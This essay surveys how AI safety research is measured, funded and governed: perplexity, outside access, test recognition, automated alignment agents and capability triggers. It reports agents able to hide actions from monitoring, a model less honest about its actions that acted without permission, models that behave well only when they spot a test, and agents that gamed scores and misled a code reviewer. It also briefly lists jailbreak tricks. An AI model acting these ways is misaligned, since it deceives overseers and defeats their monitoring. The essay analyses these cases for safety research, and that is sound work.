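Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes their models' perplexities difficult to compare. Suppose two models each give the same page a total probability of 2^(−1000). If one splits the page into 500 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(1000/500) = 4. If the other splits it into 250 longer tokens, its perplexity is 2^(1000/250) = 16, although both predicted the page equally well. Companies could agree to divide by the number of letters instead, but they would also have to agree on the text and make sure nobody had trained on it.

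InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports two more problems, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture improvements that come from letting a model reason in steps. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Perplexity measures capability, not safety, so people could at most use it to decide when to ask for evidence of safety.

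Unlike in nearly every earlier case, AI companies own both the systems and most of the instruments for measuring them. Customers could buy a chip and test it, and CASP's organisers got protein structures from laboratories that weren't competing. In AI, outsiders usually need the company's permission to look inside its systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, got access for a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all of those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

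This is good evidence that outside reviewers find problems, and a reason to have them inside AI companies permanently. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

### Who pays, and who would use the result

Companies that can afford the largest experiments are under pressure to keep releasing models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", and resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next major model until January. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose about 9% that day. But the delay is only six weeks, while 26 years passed between the first CASP and the success of AlphaFold.

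Public funders can wait longer, but ARIA's decision to cancel its £18 million award suggests that AI safety needs long-term support for general questions rather than for particular methods. Funding one method for ten years will probably waste most of the money. A funder might avoid this by supporting people who work on a general question for ten years and letting them change methods.

AI safety results have more users than they did a few years ago. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that sets out how its safety practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. In September, the company dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment (how well it does what people want). The model was less honest about its own actions and pushed ahead without permission, according to a *Wall Street Journal*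 report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A safety result can therefore stop a release, but the users who matter most are the companies that researchers are trying to check, and these companies can decide which results to act on.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would have identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then.

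Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction q of situations that it takes to be real, recognises a fraction r of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The test will then find a misbehaviour rate of

(1 − r) × q.

If q is 5% and r is 90%, the measured rate is 0.5%. A training method that taught the model only to spot tests would therefore score the same as one that cut its misbehaviour by 90%.

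Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Researchers look for signs of recognition partly by reading a model's written reasoning. The guidelines also say that the automated graders used in training should not see that reasoning, because a model penalised for what it wrote there could learn to leave it out.

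### Safety work that makes systems more capable

A useful result in AI safety can also make the systems it is meant to control more capable, whereas quantum physicists could publish a better error-correcting code without worrying that it would make errors more dangerous. In a follow-up to the 2021 list *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and a co-author assess each problem for this side effect. They distinguish honesty (a model asserts only what it believes) from truthfulness (what it asserts is true). They recommend working on honesty because training for truthfulness usually makes a model more accurate, and accuracy is a general capability.

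An AI safety problem list can sensibly include a column for how solving each problem would affect capabilities, which Hilbert's list did not need. But favoring problems that don't improve capabilities conflicts with the need for a user. One paper's problem list includes teaching models to avoid gaining more power than they need, which would slightly reduce what they can do. The paper's list of criticisms includes the question of what military would want this. A company will readily adopt a safety method that also improves its product, while methods with no such benefit may need a regulator to require them.

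### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

AI systems can now do some of the research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known problems in language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, they gave the agents three to five public benchmarks and a small open model to improve. The work then went like this:

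1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects banned shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
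5. A separate program scores the result. The agents see one another's scores and try again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which is calculated by multiplying the shares and taking a root. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent cannot win by ignoring the hardest benchmark. The program also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

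The agents improved these scores for all ten problems. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The result on the hidden benchmark is the most persuasive, although an untrained model is easy to beat.

The comparison with people is less convincing. The team asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems and gave each up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and the scoring errors followed a bell curve, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of that error above the average. Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct.

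They also caught the agents cheating with 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight, they misled the reviewer about what a method did. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the agents, reviewed their code and confirmed the cheating, so this rate is best read as a minimum.

The experiment had gaps that matter for harder problems. The team did not test whether the gains last after much more training on other tasks, and they chose only failures that show up within minutes. Failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days would take far longer to measure, so safety research might speed up less than capability research. The rules disqualified methods that reduced a model's capability but not methods that increased it. Someone could presumably also use the same agents to improve scores on capability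 benchmarks.

### Is stating the problem now the hard part?

In the agent experiment, people chose the benchmarks and the agents found the methods. Chen and colleagues report model fees of $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the graphics processors. Giving the agents a researcher's idea as a starting point made no difference in a comparison of 30 runs with an idea and 30 without. The AI systems that proved famous theorems in 2026 also answered questions that people had written down long before. This suggests that well-stated problems are becoming scarcer than people or AI systems able to solve them.

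The contrary view is that checking answers is the scarce skill. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks people cannot judge well, because their mistakes would go unnoticed. Eliciting latent knowledge is a good example of such a task. The problem was stated carefully in 2021 and prizes were offered for ideas, but there is still no test that would confirm a solution.

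The contrary view seems right about the hardest problems. AI safety has never lacked questions, and AISI's page on learning theory alone contains dozens. But few of them come with a test that would still be meaningful after an AI system had tried 1,600 times to pass it. Turning a vague worry into such a test is now the most valuable work in the field. People may not keep their advantage at this work for long, since Chen and colleagues propose software that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

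The agents also converged on similar methods, as researchers do. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which came from an influential earlier paper. The team ran two extra agents that could use only methods an AI judge rated as novel. The winning method did much better in open-ended audits of power seeking but worse in audits of flattery. A funder who relies on agents may therefore have to pay deliberately for variety. Sharing results still seems to have helped, because the agents' improvement fell from 23% to 17% when they could not read each other's findings, though this was tested in only one run.

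### Families of problems and tests that change

Chen and colleagues found that agents training against only one benchmark did not produce methods that worked elsewhere. This is direct evidence for publishing families of problems rather than single problems. Their family for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) contains three tricks, which are adding a string of odd characters, asking the model to play a role, and rewording the request. A method that makes a model resist all three has probably changed the model in some general way.

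Organisers also have to keep some of the tests in the family secret and replace them regularly, as CASP does with its proteins. New tests could come from failures in real use, as OpenAI's experience with the long-running model suggests. This works only when the first failure is mild enough to learn from, and scores on a changing test are hard to compare over time. Organisers could make scores easier to compare as CASP's assessors do, by keeping the old test alongside the new one for as long as it still separates good models from bad.

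Someone has to keep the test questions secret. A government laboratory did this for speech-recognition research. AISI could do it for AI safety because it doesn't sell models, although it would need access to the companies' latest systems.

The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, funds work on a family of problems. It started with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered grants of up to £1 million. For each topic, the problem pages explain why it matters, list subproblems that researchers have already started on and questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work, and recommend reading. Newcomers can therefore see where to begin, much as Thurston's readers could. Applicants can choose among many methods, which reduces the risk of everybody working on the same one.

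AISI's list reflects its authors' preferences, as Hilbert's did. Many of the questions on supervising capable systems concern debate, a method that AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, helped to invent. Grants give that preference more influence than it would have on an unfunded list. It's too early to say whether the project has produced answers that researchers would not have found anyway.

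### Goals with a trigger instead of a date

A funder or regulator can require a safeguard before AI systems reach some level of ability, rather than by a fixed date, which becomes wrong as soon as progress speeds up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early versions of this requirement in the policies of leading AI companies, which set conditions for halting development if the safeguards are not good enough.

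OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026 applies to each large training run, whether or not the model has a particular ability. Before a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues, the team would have to produce structured safety documents, ideally a full safety case. Several senior managers would review them, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run's leaders would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

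These rules are stronger than those of most grant-giving bodies, but the people with vetoes work for the company. OpenAI restarted its own training three days after publishing the guidelines, while it was still developing the framework to formalise them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release.

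OpenAI's November proposal is closer to a true capability trigger. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each in a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests focusing on monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability would also make a good research goal, because researchers can plant known misbehaviour and measure how much of it a monitor catches.

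Triggers have to be set early enough to leave time for a response. If a safeguard takes a year to develop and task length doubles every four months, researchers have to start when systems can handle tasks one-eighth as long as the threshold. If a company tests its models every three months, task length grows about 1.7 times between tests at the same rate, so the trigger should be set at about 60% of the level of concern. Margins based on the slower seven-month doubling time would be too small if the four-month one turned out to be right.

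A company also has a reason to find that its model is still just below the threshold, especially if its rivals have made no similar promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI legislation, including a ban on training or deploying more capable systems without matching safeguards and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. OpenAI's November text leaves open how anyone would enforce its limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could check the companies' measurements against one another, and its checks would be more convincing if people outside the companies could also order the tests.
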